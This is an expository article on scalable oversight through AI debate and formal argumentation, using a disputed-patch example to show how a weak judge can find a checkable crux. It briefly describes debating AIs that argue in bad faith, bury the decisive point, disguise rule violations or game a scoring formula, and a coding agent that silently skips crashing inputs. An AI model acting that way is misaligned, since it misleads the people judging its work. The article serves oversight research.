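# Using formal argumentation to find checkable cruxes in disputes between AIs

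## What a checkable crux is and why a weak judge needs one

Formal argumentation is a branch of logic and artificial intelligence that treats a dispute as a set of arguments plus a record of which argument attacks which. A program can use this record to work out which conclusions survive. It can also look for cruxes, which are disputed claims that, if settled, would change or determine the verdict on the main question. AI safety researchers are interested in cruxes because they expect that people will often have to decide between two capable AI systems that disagree, without being able to follow the whole argument. A person in that position may still be able to check one small claim on which the verdict depends.

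### The oversight problem

Developers train AI models in part by rewarding the outputs that a judge prefers, where the judge is a human or a model that stands in for one. This method depends on the judge being able to tell good work from bad. Most people can say which of two summaries of a short article is better, but their opinions of a ten-thousand-line change to an operating system, or a proof in a field they never studied, would not be useful for training.

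Researchers call this difficulty scalable oversight. Its definition has shifted, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) records. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote of making effective use of limited human oversight, while in 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Hiring more supervisors helps when hours are short, but much less when supervisors cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. Such supervisors are the weak judges of this section's title, meaning people or models less capable than the AIs whose dispute they must decide. The gap in capability also tends to widen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests by Engels and colleagues of four oversight games, in which every protocol succeeded less often as the overseen system grew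 stronger.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. A function *f* maps each situation *x* to the right response *f*(*x*), and an AI can compute *f* but humans cannot. Humans need a way to train a model to compute *f* and a way to check that a trained model does so.

After training, the same problem arises when a person asks one model a question and must decide whether to accept the answer. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), when Michael and colleagues studied it with human judges in 2023, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a consultancy, the judge hears from no one who both knows the evidence and has a reason to bring it up.

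### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding such a party. Their basic game has five steps:

1. Two AI agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer (they may give the same one).
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins, for instance by asking which one said the most useful true thing.
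5. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The verdicts are the training signal. After training, the agent can answer without a debate. The proposal rests on one empirical claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent that plays well should end up telling the truth, since its opponent would expose any lie.

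In the paper's first example, two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose Bali. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns. Many relevant considerations, such as the beaches or the time of year, never come up. The full reason for the right answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, which is much too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path down the tree, and when both agents choose their moves well, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree.

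A debate should end on a claim small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two players, but not the judge, see a photograph of a cat or a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says that a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob, who is lying, says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that a blade of grass would leave green at the top or bottom of a thin rectangle she has drawn. They continue until they disagree about a particular pixel that Bob can't plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it. The honest side usually won in informal play, but the paper reports no formal experiment with this game.

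A harder thought experiment concerns a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 contains the first mistake. Bob claims that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. Because Alice has said this is the first mistake, she cannot switch to another lemma each time Bob answers her. They continue until they disagree about a single inference, which may well involve terms the judge does not know. Someone who has never heard of a functor can still see that if forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, then the left adjoint of a forgetful functor is unique too. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this. They asked whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand, and whether an agent could slip a hidden flaw past both its opponent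 and the judge.

Later versions of debate have the same structure. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), the debaters zoom in on one sub-problem after another along a single branch, and the human rules only on the last. The evidence that debate helps judges is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% but did not consistently help weaker AI judges. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

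*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as eventually narrowing to an easily verifiable claim. This is a prediction about how skilled agents will play, but none of the five steps identifies that claim, and a judge who reads the transcript cannot independently tell whether the agents stopped at the right one.

### Double crux

The idea of looking for the claim deliberately comes from a technique for people. Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, described an exercise from the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality, an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Two people disagree about a statement A, say that middle school students should wear uniforms. They search for a second statement B that meets three conditions:

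- They disagree about B as well.
- The person who believes A would give it up if B turned out to be false.
- The person who rejects A would accept it if B turned out to be true.

In the uniforms example, B might be the claim that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. The last two conditions together mean that, for these two people, A is true exactly when B is. Moving from A to B helps because B should be closer to something a person can look up or measure, though Sabien treats this as an ideal, not a requirement. If B is as hard to settle as A, the pair repeat the process from B to find a C, then a D, until they reach something they can research or test. Sabien writes in the handbook version of *Double Crux* that, at best, they arrive at "some checkable fact or runnable experiment".

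The technique assumes good faith. Each person knows the structure of their own beliefs better than anyone else does, and volunteers it. People who argue to win have the opposite incentive, and Sabien gives the example of someone who buries the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the others. An AI whose reward depends on winning a debate has that incentive too. A judge therefore cannot simply ask the debaters for the crux and trust the reply; the crux has to come out of the recorded exchange, where anyone can test whether the verdict depends on it. (Even among cooperative humans the support for double crux is anecdotal. The handbook says it has yet to receive formal study.)

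In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) extended the term to language models. They run a model many times on the same decision and call a sub-question a crux if the runs disagree on it and a different answer might have changed the conclusion. One of their examples is a coding agent that skips every input that crashes its pipeline. The agent has assumed that the skipped inputs do not matter. Whether they matter is an unstated crux of the researcher's decision to accept the change.

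### A disputed patch

A small case from software will serve as the running example. Two AIs dispute whether a patch, meaning a proposed change to a program, is safe to merge into the main code. Their exchange has produced six arguments:

- **(a)** The patch is safe to merge.
- **(b)** Overlapping writes can lose data.
- **(c)** The code holds a lock throughout. (A lock lets only one process write at a time.)
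- **(d)** The code releases the lock on the retry path, the part that runs when a first attempt fails.
- **(e)** The patch removes a public function, one that other people's programs may call.
- **(f)** The function was never public.

The arguments can be drawn as a graph with seven arrows, each of them an attack. Argument (a) is at the top, attacked by (b) on the left and (e) on the right. Argument (c) is below (b) and attacks it, since overlapping writes cannot happen while the lock holds. Argument (d) is below (c), and the two attack each other because the code cannot both hold the lock throughout and release it partway. On the right, (f) is below (e), and these two also attack each other. Neither (d) nor (f) attacks (a) directly, so each bears on the patch only through the arguments in between. An arrow means that somebody raised an objection, whether or not the objection succeeds.

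### Disputed, decisive and checkable

A crux is useful to a weak judge only if the AIs dispute it, it decides the verdict, and the judge can check it. People often conflate these properties, but many claims have only one or two of them.

A claim is disputed when one AI asserts it and the other denies it. If both AIs accept that two processes write to the same file, that claim is not a crux of their dispute, even if the judge privately doubts it. Irving and colleagues worried about this case, in which an argument relies on premises that both agents accept and the human does not. Disagreement is also not enough to make a claim a crux. The two AIs could argue for pages about whether the patch names its variables well, and a judge could settle the question in a minute, but the answer would not affect whether to merge the patch.

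Whether a claim is decisive depends on the rest of the dispute. If the judge finds that the code releases the lock on the retry path, the data-loss objection holds and the patch is unsafe, whatever is true of the public function. If the code holds the lock throughout, that objection fails, but the question of the public function remains open. The claim about the lock therefore settles the verdict only if it turns out that the code releases the lock. By Sabien's conditions it is not a double crux, since the AI that opposes the patch has a second objection and would not concede after losing the first. It is still a crux in the sense used here, which requires only that settling the claim could change or fix the verdict.

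Some disputes have no single decisive claim. Sabien mentions pairs who each find about eight co-cruxes, any five of which would suffice. Irving and colleagues raise the related case of a strong conclusion built from several weak pieces of evidence. They suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

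Reber and colleagues mention CruxBench, a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that helps to separate the first two properties. It scores a crux by how far resolving it moves a prediction market, which measures decisiveness. Reber and colleagues instead look for questions on which a model's own forecasts differ, which is closer to measuring dispute. A question could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

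A claim is checkable for a given judge if that judge can verify it with a stated amount of effort and a stated error rate. A working programmer can probably settle the question about the retry path by reading one branch of one function, but a judge who does not program would need someone to supply a test to run. If the AIs' dispute came down to whether overlapping writes will be common under next year's traffic, that claim might be disputed and decisive, but nobody could check it today.

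Checking a proof does not always require understanding it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each inference. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, observed that humans seemed to understand hardly any of the proofs in the release at the time. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz and her colleagues spent weeks working through this one after Lean had checked it. Few disputes outside mathematics come in a form that a machine can verify line by line, so a human or a weaker model usually has to check them and will sometimes make mistakes.

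The judge's error rate matters because each wrong verdict can lead the learner to make several mistakes. Lechner and colleagues construct learning problems in which the best deterministic learner makes at most *d* mistakes when the judge is always right, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes when *k* of the judge's verdicts are wrong.

### The complexity classes

Finding a crux takes computation, sometimes a great deal of it, and theorists sort such costs into classes of yes-or-no questions.

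- **P** contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find.
- **coNP** contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof of that kind.
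- **The polynomial hierarchy** contains the questions that a polynomial-time referee can settle after a fixed number of alternating moves, of the form "is there a claim such that, for every reply, there is an answer...".
- **PSPACE** contains the questions that a computer can answer with an amount of memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it runs.

Irving and colleagues use these classes to describe which questions a judge limited to polynomial-time work can answer with different amounts of help. Alone, the judge can answer questions in P. With one AI to present solutions, the judge reaches NP, and a second AI that may reply takes the judge into the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question's length, perfect play reaches PSPACE. They call this an analogy and do not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues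 are more sceptical. They think an AI's advantage over humans will lie mostly in what it has learned about the world, and that no AI is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP).

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, so calling a search NP-hard means that no known method is fast on every case. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the standard NP problem 3SAT requires fully exponential time. According to Aaronson, the new algorithm takes roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps, still far more than any polynomial. The result leaves P versus NP open, as 陳 (2026) noted at the end of November in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*.

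### The order of the task

Finding a checkable crux begins with rules for the exchange, so that the AIs state their claims and answer each other's objections. Someone must then choose a rule for deciding which arguments to accept and record the exchange as a graph. A program can search that graph for the smallest set of claims that settles the dispute. If the search would take too much computation, the AIs have to narrow the dispute round by round instead. Before the judge checks the crux, someone must test whether the verdict depends on it. The judge also needs ways to notice manipulation, or a dispute that no check can settle. Researchers have proved theoretical results about some of these steps and tested others in experiments, but no published study appears to have run the whole sequence.

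## Setting the stages and rules of the exchange

Two AIs that argue without rules can write at length and give a judge nothing to check. Either can assert a claim and refuse to support it, rebut an objection that nobody raised, or deny late in the exchange what it granted early on. Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst began to develop in Amsterdam around 1980, provides detailed rules against such conduct. It treats an argument as a methodical exchange of moves between two parties, and each move as an act that commits the speaker to something. *Rules for Argumentation in Dialogues* (van Eemeren and Grootendorst, 1988) calls regulated discussion the basic principle of reasonableness. The theory's model is the critical discussion, an idealized dispute in which two parties test a standpoint and settle their difference on the merits.

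### The four stages

A critical discussion begins with the confrontation stage, in which one party puts forward a standpoint and the other doubts it. This stage must produce an exact statement of the difference of opinion. *A dialogue game for critical discussion* (Visser, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of difference. In a non-mixed difference, the second party only doubts the standpoint, so only the first party has to defend one. In a mixed difference, the second party holds the opposite view, and each side must defend its own standpoint in a separate discussion. In the patch dispute, an AI that says nobody has shown the patch to be safe only needs to raise doubts, but an AI that says the patch will lose data must argue for that claim. A judge deciding whether to merge the patch often needs only the non-mixed version, since an undefended claim of safety is reason enough to wait.

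The second stage is called the opening stage. The parties agree to settle the dispute by argument rather than, say, by drawing lots, and they decide who will defend the standpoint (the protagonist) and who will question it (the antagonist). They also agree on rules and on a list of premises that both accept. The list matters most for finding a crux, because a claim that both AIs accept can't be the crux.

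In the argumentation stage, the protagonist gives arguments and the antagonist responds. The antagonist can attack an argument's content, by rejecting its premise, or its force, by denying that the premise supports the conclusion. For example, an AI could attack an argument's force by accepting that the code holds a lock but denying that the lock prevents overlapping writes, perhaps because the second process runs on another machine. A program will later build its graph from these arguments and attacks. This stage also shows whether the judge would have to check a fact or an inference.

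In the concluding stage, either the protagonist must retract the standpoint or the antagonist must withdraw the doubt. If neither happens, the dispute is unresolved. A forced retraction is informative because it shows which lost claim the standpoint depended on. But it doesn't establish the opposite standpoint, so retracting the claim that the patch is safe doesn't show that it is unsafe.

An analyst can also apply the stages to an argument that has already taken place. *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998) describes an overview that sets out the difference of opinion, the parties' positions and starting premises, and their arguments and criticisms, including implicit ones. The analyst could make such an overview from a free-form transcript of two AIs arguing, but would have to guess at the premises the AIs never stated.

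### The ten rules

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst published seventeen rules for such a discussion in 1984 and later recast them as ten, as *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) recounts. In short form, the ten are:

1. **Freedom.** Neither party may stop the other from advancing or questioning a standpoint.
2. **Obligation to defend.** Whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request.
3. **Standpoint.** An attack must address what the other party actually put forward.
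4. **Relevance.** A defence must consist of arguments that bear on the standpoint.
5. **Unexpressed premises.** A party may not disown a premise it left implicit, or invent one for its opponent.
6. **Starting points.** A party may not pass off a premise as agreed, or deny one that is.
7. **Validity.** Reasoning that a party spells out in full must be logically valid.
8. **Argument schemes.** Other reasoning must follow a suitable pattern, such as an appeal to authority or an analogy, and apply it correctly.
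9. **Closure.** A party whose defence fails must give up the standpoint, and a party whose doubts have met a conclusive answer must give up the doubts.
10. **Language.** Neither party may speak unclearly or deliberately misread the other.

In this theory, a move that breaks any of these rules is a fallacy because it makes the dispute harder to resolve. An AI that answers a challenge by personally guaranteeing that the patch is safe breaks rule 2, no matter how trustworthy the AI is.

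Rule 2 places the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. Visser works from a longer, technical version of the code, whose fifteen rules add detail. A party that accepts a challenge must keep defending its standpoint until it succeeds or retracts. It may decline a challenge only if the challenger won't accept any shared premises or rules, which is close to what philosophers call deep disagreement. It never has to defend the same standpoint twice against the same opponent on the same premises. Without this protection, an AI could restart a lost argument until the judge ran out of time.

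Rule 6 depends on the list from the opening stage. When the antagonist challenges a premise, the parties first check whether it is on the list. If it isn't, they can apply a test they agreed on beforehand, such as looking the matter up in an encyclopaedia, or open a sub-discussion about the premise. A weak judge could take part at this point. The AIs might agree in advance to settle a factual premise by a particular test run or by the judge's own reading of one function. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst were writing about human discussants, but their procedure allows such a check.

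The technical rules for closing the exchange define when a defense or an attack is conclusive. The protagonist has conclusively defended a standpoint if the antagonist has defeated neither the content nor the force of the supporting argument. The antagonist has conclusively attacked it only after defeating every argument that the protagonist offered directly in its support. An AI that refutes only the weakest of its opponent's three independent arguments has therefore not yet conclusively attacked the standpoint.

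### The opening stage of the patch dispute

The opening stage is hard to complete. *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage* (Krabbe, 2006) lists what the parties are supposed to settle before the first argument. They have to decide whether to have a discussion, under which rules and in which roles. They then have to agree on a logic, acceptable patterns of argument, basic premises, and ways to test each of these in doubtful cases. Nobody knows in advance which premises an argument will need, so the parties cannot tell when their list of premises is complete. If they disagree about a proposed premise and decide to argue about it, the new argument needs its own opening stage, which may produce another disagreement, and so on.

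Krabbe also saw a problem if the parties succeed, because fixing their premises and logic may also fix the outcome. In his example of this stage, Ophelia and Polonius dispute whether dolphins are astoundingly intelligent. Ophelia agrees that scientific journals count as authorities and that any species that uses proper names must be astoundingly intelligent. Polonius has a journal that he says reports that dolphins use names, so Ophelia is close to losing before the argument begins.

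His remedy is to spread the work out. The parties choose the rules outside the discussion. In the opening stage they only exchange offers, which they accept or reject without argument, and this prevents an endless series of opening stages. They discuss testing procedures only when a doubt arises, and the antagonist may concede further premises at any time. This arrangement seems well suited to AIs, since a developer can impose the rules in advance.

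In the patch dispute, the supporter is the AI that wants to merge the patch, and the critic is the other AI. Their opening stage might go as follows.

| Premise offered | Offered by | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Two processes write to the same file. | Critic | Accepted |
| If the code releases the lock on the retry path, overlapping writes can lose data. | Critic | Accepted |
| The code holds the lock throughout. | Supporter | Rejected |
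| The project's documentation decides which functions are public, and it does not list the removed one. | Supporter | Accepted |

The critic has accepted the last premise and so conceded (f), that the function was never public. Objection (e), that the patch removes a public function, now contradicts an agreed premise, and rule 6 prevents the critic from raising it again. The right-hand branch, (e) and (f), therefore drops out, and the graph goes from six arguments and seven attacks to four of each: (b) attacks (a), (c) attacks (b), and (c) and (d) attack each other.

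The concession also means that either finding about the lock would now settle the verdict. Before it, only a finding that the code releases the lock could have done so. The claim about the lock now meets Sabien's conditions for a double crux. Had the supporter instead conceded that the function was public, and that removing it made the patch unsafe, the dispute would have ended in the opening stage. Krabbe would find that result odd for a theory of argument, but a judge with little time would probably welcome it.

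### Commitments, moves and replies

Running a critical discussion by computer requires turning its rules into a dialogue game. According to Visser, such a game needs rules for the starting position, the available moves, the effect of each move on the players' commitments, the order of moves, and the end of the game.

Each player's commitments go into a commitment store, a device Visser takes from the philosopher Charles Hamblin's 1970 work. The store contains the propositions and inferences that the player must defend if challenged. Both players can read both stores, but each can change only its own. A store records what a player has publicly taken on, which may differ from what it believes. This fits van Eemeren and Grootendorst's original theory, in which speakers take on commitments regardless of their mental state. It is also convenient with AIs, because their beliefs are hard to establish.

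Visser builds up the model in steps, as Walton and Krabbe had done with their own dialogue systems in 1995. His simplest game, CRIT1, covers only the argumentation stage. Let *SP* be the set of agreed starting points, *Stp* the standpoint, and *Arg* the argument for it. At the outset the protagonist's store contains *SP* and *Stp*, and the antagonist's store contains *SP* but not *Stp*. The game then goes like this:

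1. The protagonist advances *Arg*. This adds *Arg*, and the inference from *Arg* to *Stp*, to the protagonist's store.
2. The antagonist accepts the argument, doubts *Arg*, or doubts the inference.
3. The protagonist either retracts the argument or calls for a check. If the doubt concerned *Arg*, the players check whether *Arg* is in *SP*. If it concerned the inference, they check whether *Stp* follows from *Arg* in propositional logic.
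4. If the check succeeds, the antagonist must accept the argument or raise the other doubt. If it fails, the antagonist declares a successful attack and the protagonist has to retract.
5. Acceptance wins the game for the protagonist, and retraction wins it for the antagonist.

No player may make the same move twice, so a game lasts at most seven moves. In a later paper on the concluding stage, Krabbe repeats the common wisdom that it is easier to get into an argument than out of one. CRIT1 avoids this difficulty because the players run out of legal moves.

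The drawback is that CRIT1 fully reproduces Krabbe's worry about the opening stage. If the antagonist raises both doubts, the protagonist can win only with a premise that is already in *SP* and already implies the standpoint. Suppose the supporter argues that the code holds the lock throughout, and the critic doubts it. If the claim isn't in *SP*, the supporter has to retract it, even if it is true. Visser's third game, CRIT3, lets a player back up a premise with a further argument. For crux-finding, the forced retraction is a natural point for the judge to check the premise, since the AIs dispute it and the game has no other way to settle it. Visser's games include no outside judge, so this use of them is only a proposal.

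Other designs have looser rules. Visser reports that Krabbe's own formal system for critical discussion, CD1, allows several moves per turn and lets the antagonist criticise propositions one at a time, which would help isolate a single claim. In Henry Prakken's persuasion dialogues, a player may reply to any earlier move, not just the last, so it can return to a branch it had left.

Software can enforce only some of the ten rules. It can reject a move that challenges a standpoint nobody advanced, or that denies a listed starting point. Rules 4 and 10 depend on meaning, so a person or a model would have to judge whether an argument is relevant or a phrase is misleadingly vague.

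### A game that matches the grounded labelling

A different kind of game is played on a finished graph to determine whether a given argument survives. A common standard for survival is the grounded labelling, the most cautious consistent way to mark every argument as in, out or undecided. An argument is in when all its attackers are out, and out when at least one attacker is in. The grounded labelling accepts only the arguments that these conditions force it to accept. *Poles Apart* (Podlaszewski, 2015) develops a persuasion dialogue for this labelling.

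In the simplest game for this labelling, a proponent states an argument, an opponent names an attacker of it, the proponent names an attacker of that, and so on. Only the opponent may repeat arguments, and a player who cannot move loses. On a finite graph, the proponent has a winning strategy exactly when the grounded labelling marks the first argument as "in".

The proof uses the fact that a program can build the set of accepted arguments in steps. It first accepts every argument that has no attackers, then, at each later step, every argument whose attackers are each attacked by an argument already accepted. If an argument is in the set, the proponent can answer each attack on it with an argument from an earlier step. The proponent therefore never repeats an argument, and eventually reaches one that nothing attacks. Conversely, if the proponent has a winning strategy, every line of play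 under it ends in an argument without attackers. That argument is in the set, and working backwards shows that all the other arguments the proponent used are too.

On the reduced patch graph, the proponent opens with (a), the claim that the patch is safe. The opponent plays (b), data loss, the proponent plays (c), the lock, and the opponent plays (d), the retry path. Only (c) attacks (d), and the proponent has already used it, so the proponent loses. This loss means that (a) is undecided rather than out. If the judge reads the code and finds that it never releases the lock, (d) disappears and the proponent wins. Here the proponent got stuck at (d), the claim that the judge needs to check. In a larger graph, a player may get stuck at many claims, and not all of them will matter to the verdict.

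### Staged exchanges between language models

Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, used the four stages of a critical discussion to criticise a chatbot. They asked ChatGPT how to convince one's parents to buy a new smartphone, and it replied with a list of tactics. The reply fell short at every stage. ChatGPT did not question the user's position or ask for the reasons behind it, gave one-sided arguments, and never discussed the conclusion with the user.

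As an alternative, they wrote a prompt that has one model play four "parrots". (Critics have called language models stochastic parrots.) One parrot challenges starting points, another rebuts, a third offers alternatives and a fourth criticises the reasoning. In sample dialogues, ChatGPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used all four, while Llama 3.1 used only two. The parrots speak in no fixed order, so the prototype has the moves of a critical discussion without its stages. It is meant to make users think harder about their own views, rather than to act as a judge.

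*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes CHAL, a system closer to a full protocol. The paper starts from an earlier finding that ordinary debate between models leaves the expected correctness of their answers unchanged, unless something in the debate's structure favours corrections. CHAL has six stages: briefing, opening positions, cross-examination, rebuttal, adjudication and belief revision. The last four repeat in every round. A challenged agent must refute the challenge, concede, or defer. A separate model then upholds the challenge, upholds the rebuttal, or declares the matter unresolved. If it upholds the challenge, the agent must weaken at least one part of its position, much as rule 9 would require.

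Each agent's position is a graph in which every definition, assumption, piece of evidence and claim has a strength between 0 and 1. No claim may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on. By default, the strength of the main thesis is

*s* = (average strength of the claims) × *n*/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of claims. Three claims at 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.6. If a successful challenge cuts an assumption under one of them to 0.2, that claim falls to 0.2 as well and the thesis drops to 0.45. This makes it easy to see which losses hurt. But the agent can climb back to 0.6 by adding three fresh claims at 0.8, without repairing the damage. A formula that rewards extra claims gives agents a reason to bury the decisive one, as Sabien's debater did with a list of eleven points.

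Giovannelli and Kent ran their main tests on the question of whether free will exists, with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. When the adjudicator scored arguments by logic alone, an agent with an empiricist outlook did better than one with a supernaturalist outlook. When it scored them by ethics alone, the result reversed. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the judge's scoring criterion, at least on a question with no agreed answer. They also varied the council's membership and the topic, but they never compared CHAL with the same agents arguing without stages. Musi and colleagues did not make this comparison either, so neither project shows that staging itself improves the outcome. CHAL also lacks a stage in which agents agree on shared premises, the step that halved the patch dispute.

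### Parties that only want to win

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's *A Systematic Theory of Argumentation* offers its code to discussants who want to resolve their differences reasonably. An AI rewarded for winning does not have that aim and may argue in bad faith or withhold an argument that would hurt its case, so a model of reasonable discussion can seem unsuited to disputes between such AIs.

Pragma-dialecticians reply that the model is a norm for judging conduct, not a prediction about motives. Rules of discussion are social rules, which people can break. In the restricted sense used in van Eemeren and Grootendorst's 1988 article, convincing someone means getting that person to state acceptance, because nobody can observe or regulate inner conviction. On this view, the judge only has to check whether each of an AI's moves was allowed, not whether the AI is sincere. A developer could go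 further and make an AI lose the debate if it breaks a rule.

Such a norm helps only if somebody notices violations. In experiments that ended in 2008, van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels had people rate the reasonableness of moves in short dialogues on a seven-point scale. The dialogues contained clear-cut examples of 24 kinds of fallacy, and participants rated all but one kind below the midpoint. The exception was tu quoque, in which someone dismisses a criticism because the critic is guilty of the same thing. But in later experiments, people found a threat more reasonable when it could pass as friendly advice, and a personal attack more reasonable when it looked like a reply to someone posing as an expert. A capable AI that gains from breaking a rule therefore has good reason to disguise the violation.

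Following the rules perfectly would not guarantee a correct verdict. *Pragma-Dialectics And The Function Of Argumentation* (2006) examines how the theory bears on acquiring true or justified beliefs, and notes that the theory's stated aim is to eliminate a difference of opinion. Two parties can do that by agreeing on something false. In the patch dispute, both AIs might sincerely accept that the documentation lists every public function when it is out of date. They would have followed all ten rules, but the judge, who checked only the lock, would approve a patch that breaks other people's programs.

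## Choosing the rule that decides which arguments stand

A regulated exchange produces a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which. A program then needs a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. Most such rules derive from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which begins with a mock dispute between two speakers, A and B, whose countries are at war. A says that B's government is blocking negotiations by not recognising A's government. B answers that A's government doesn't recognise B's either. A replies that B's government is a terrorist government, which would justify the refusal. If nobody speaks again, A wins. Dung's theory formalises the saying that whoever has the last word laughs best.

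### Frameworks and admissible sets

Dung's argumentation framework is a pair (*A*, *R*), where *A* is a set of arguments and *R* is a set of attacks between them. Each attack is an ordered pair (*x*, *y*), meaning that *x* attacks *y*. The arguments have no internal structure. The patch dispute has six arguments and seven attacks.

A semantics is a rule that says which sets of arguments can stand together. Dung's semantics rest on three definitions:

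- A set *S* is conflict-free if no member of *S* attacks a member of *S*.
- *S* defends an argument *x* if, for every *y* that attacks *x*, some member of *S* attacks *y*.
- *S* is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

In the patch dispute, the set {a, c, f} is admissible. Argument (c), that the code holds the lock, attacks both the data-loss objection (b) and its own attacker (d). Argument (f), that the function was never public, attacks (e). The set {a, d} is conflict-free but not admissible, since nothing in it attacks (b) or (e). The empty set is always admissible because it has no members to defend.

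The characteristic function *F* takes a set and returns everything that the set defends:

*F*(*S*) = {*x* in *A* : *S* defends *x*}.

Adding arguments to *S* never removes any from *F*(*S*), because the larger set still defends everything the smaller one did. A conflict-free set *S* is admissible exactly when *F*(*S*) contains it. Dung calls a conflict-free set *S* a complete extension if *F*(*S*) equals *S*, meaning that *S* contains every argument it defends and no others.

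### Four semantics

Each complete extension corresponds to one complete labelling, in which the extension's members are in, the arguments they attack are out, and the rest are undecided. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin show in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* that a labelling is complete exactly when it meets the two conditions already given for the grounded labelling: an argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out, and out if and only if at least one attacker is in.

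Dung's other semantics each pick out some of the complete labellings.

| Semantics | As a set of arguments | As a labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | A conflict-free set with *F*(*S*) = *S* | Any labelling that meets both conditions |
| Grounded | The smallest complete extension | The complete labelling with the fewest arguments in |
| Preferred | An admissible set that no larger admissible set contains | A complete labelling whose accepted set cannot grow |
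| Stable | A conflict-free set that attacks everything outside it | A complete labelling with nothing undecided |

Every framework has exactly one grounded labelling and at least one preferred labelling, often several, but it may have no stable labelling. Building the grounded labelling step by step, starting from the arguments with no attackers, is the same as applying *F* to the empty set, then to the result, and so on until nothing changes. In each round the program also marks as out whatever the accepted arguments attack, and at the end it marks the remaining arguments as undecided.

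In Dung's dispute, nothing attacks the remark about terrorism, so it is in, and the second speaker's reply, which it attacks, is out. In the next round, the first speaker's opening argument is also in because its only attacker is out.

Dung proved that a finite framework with no loops of attack has only one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. The choice of semantics therefore matters only when arguments attack one another in a loop. When two AIs contradict each other on a point of fact, their arguments attack each other and form such a loop.

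### The nine labellings of the patch dispute

The patch graph has two loops, one between (c) and (d) and the other between (e) and (f). Each loop can be labelled in three ways, because either argument can be in with the other out, or both can be undecided. The label of (c) determines the label of (b), and the labels of (b) and (e) together determine the label of (a), so the graph has nine complete labellings. The cells below show the label of (a), the claim that the patch is safe.

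| | (f) in, (e) out | (e) in, (f) out | (e) and (f) undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(c) in, (d) and (b) out** | in | out | undecided |
| **(d) and (b) in, (c) out** | out | out | out |
| **(b), (c) and (d) undecided** | undecided | out | undecided |

The patch is safe in one labelling, unsafe to merge in five and undecided in three. The grounded labelling is the cell at the bottom right. All six arguments are undecided there because every argument in the graph has an attacker, so the iteration stops in its first round. The four preferred labellings are the cells in the top two rows of the first two columns, and (a) is labelled "in" in one of them. They leave no argument undecided, so they are also the stable labellings.

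The grounded labelling shows a judge what the exchange has already settled. Here that is nothing, so a judge who has to decide now has no grounds in the exchange for merging the patch. The preferred labellings show what is still open. *Quantifying Disagreement in Argument-based Reasoning* (Booth, Caminada and colleagues, 2012) treats complete labellings as the reasonable positions people can hold on the same evidence, as when jurors hear the same trial and disagree about the verdict. If an argument has the same label in every preferred labelling, its label doesn't depend on who is right in the open disputes. In the patch dispute, all six arguments change labels from one preferred labelling to another. But they fall into two groups, and the labels within each group change together, which the theory of critical sets makes use of.

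Only one of the two possible findings about the lock settles the verdict by itself, since the grid's middle row contains only "out" while its top row contains all three labels. To record a finding, a program deletes the argument the judge has refuted, (c) or (d), and recomputes the grounded labelling.

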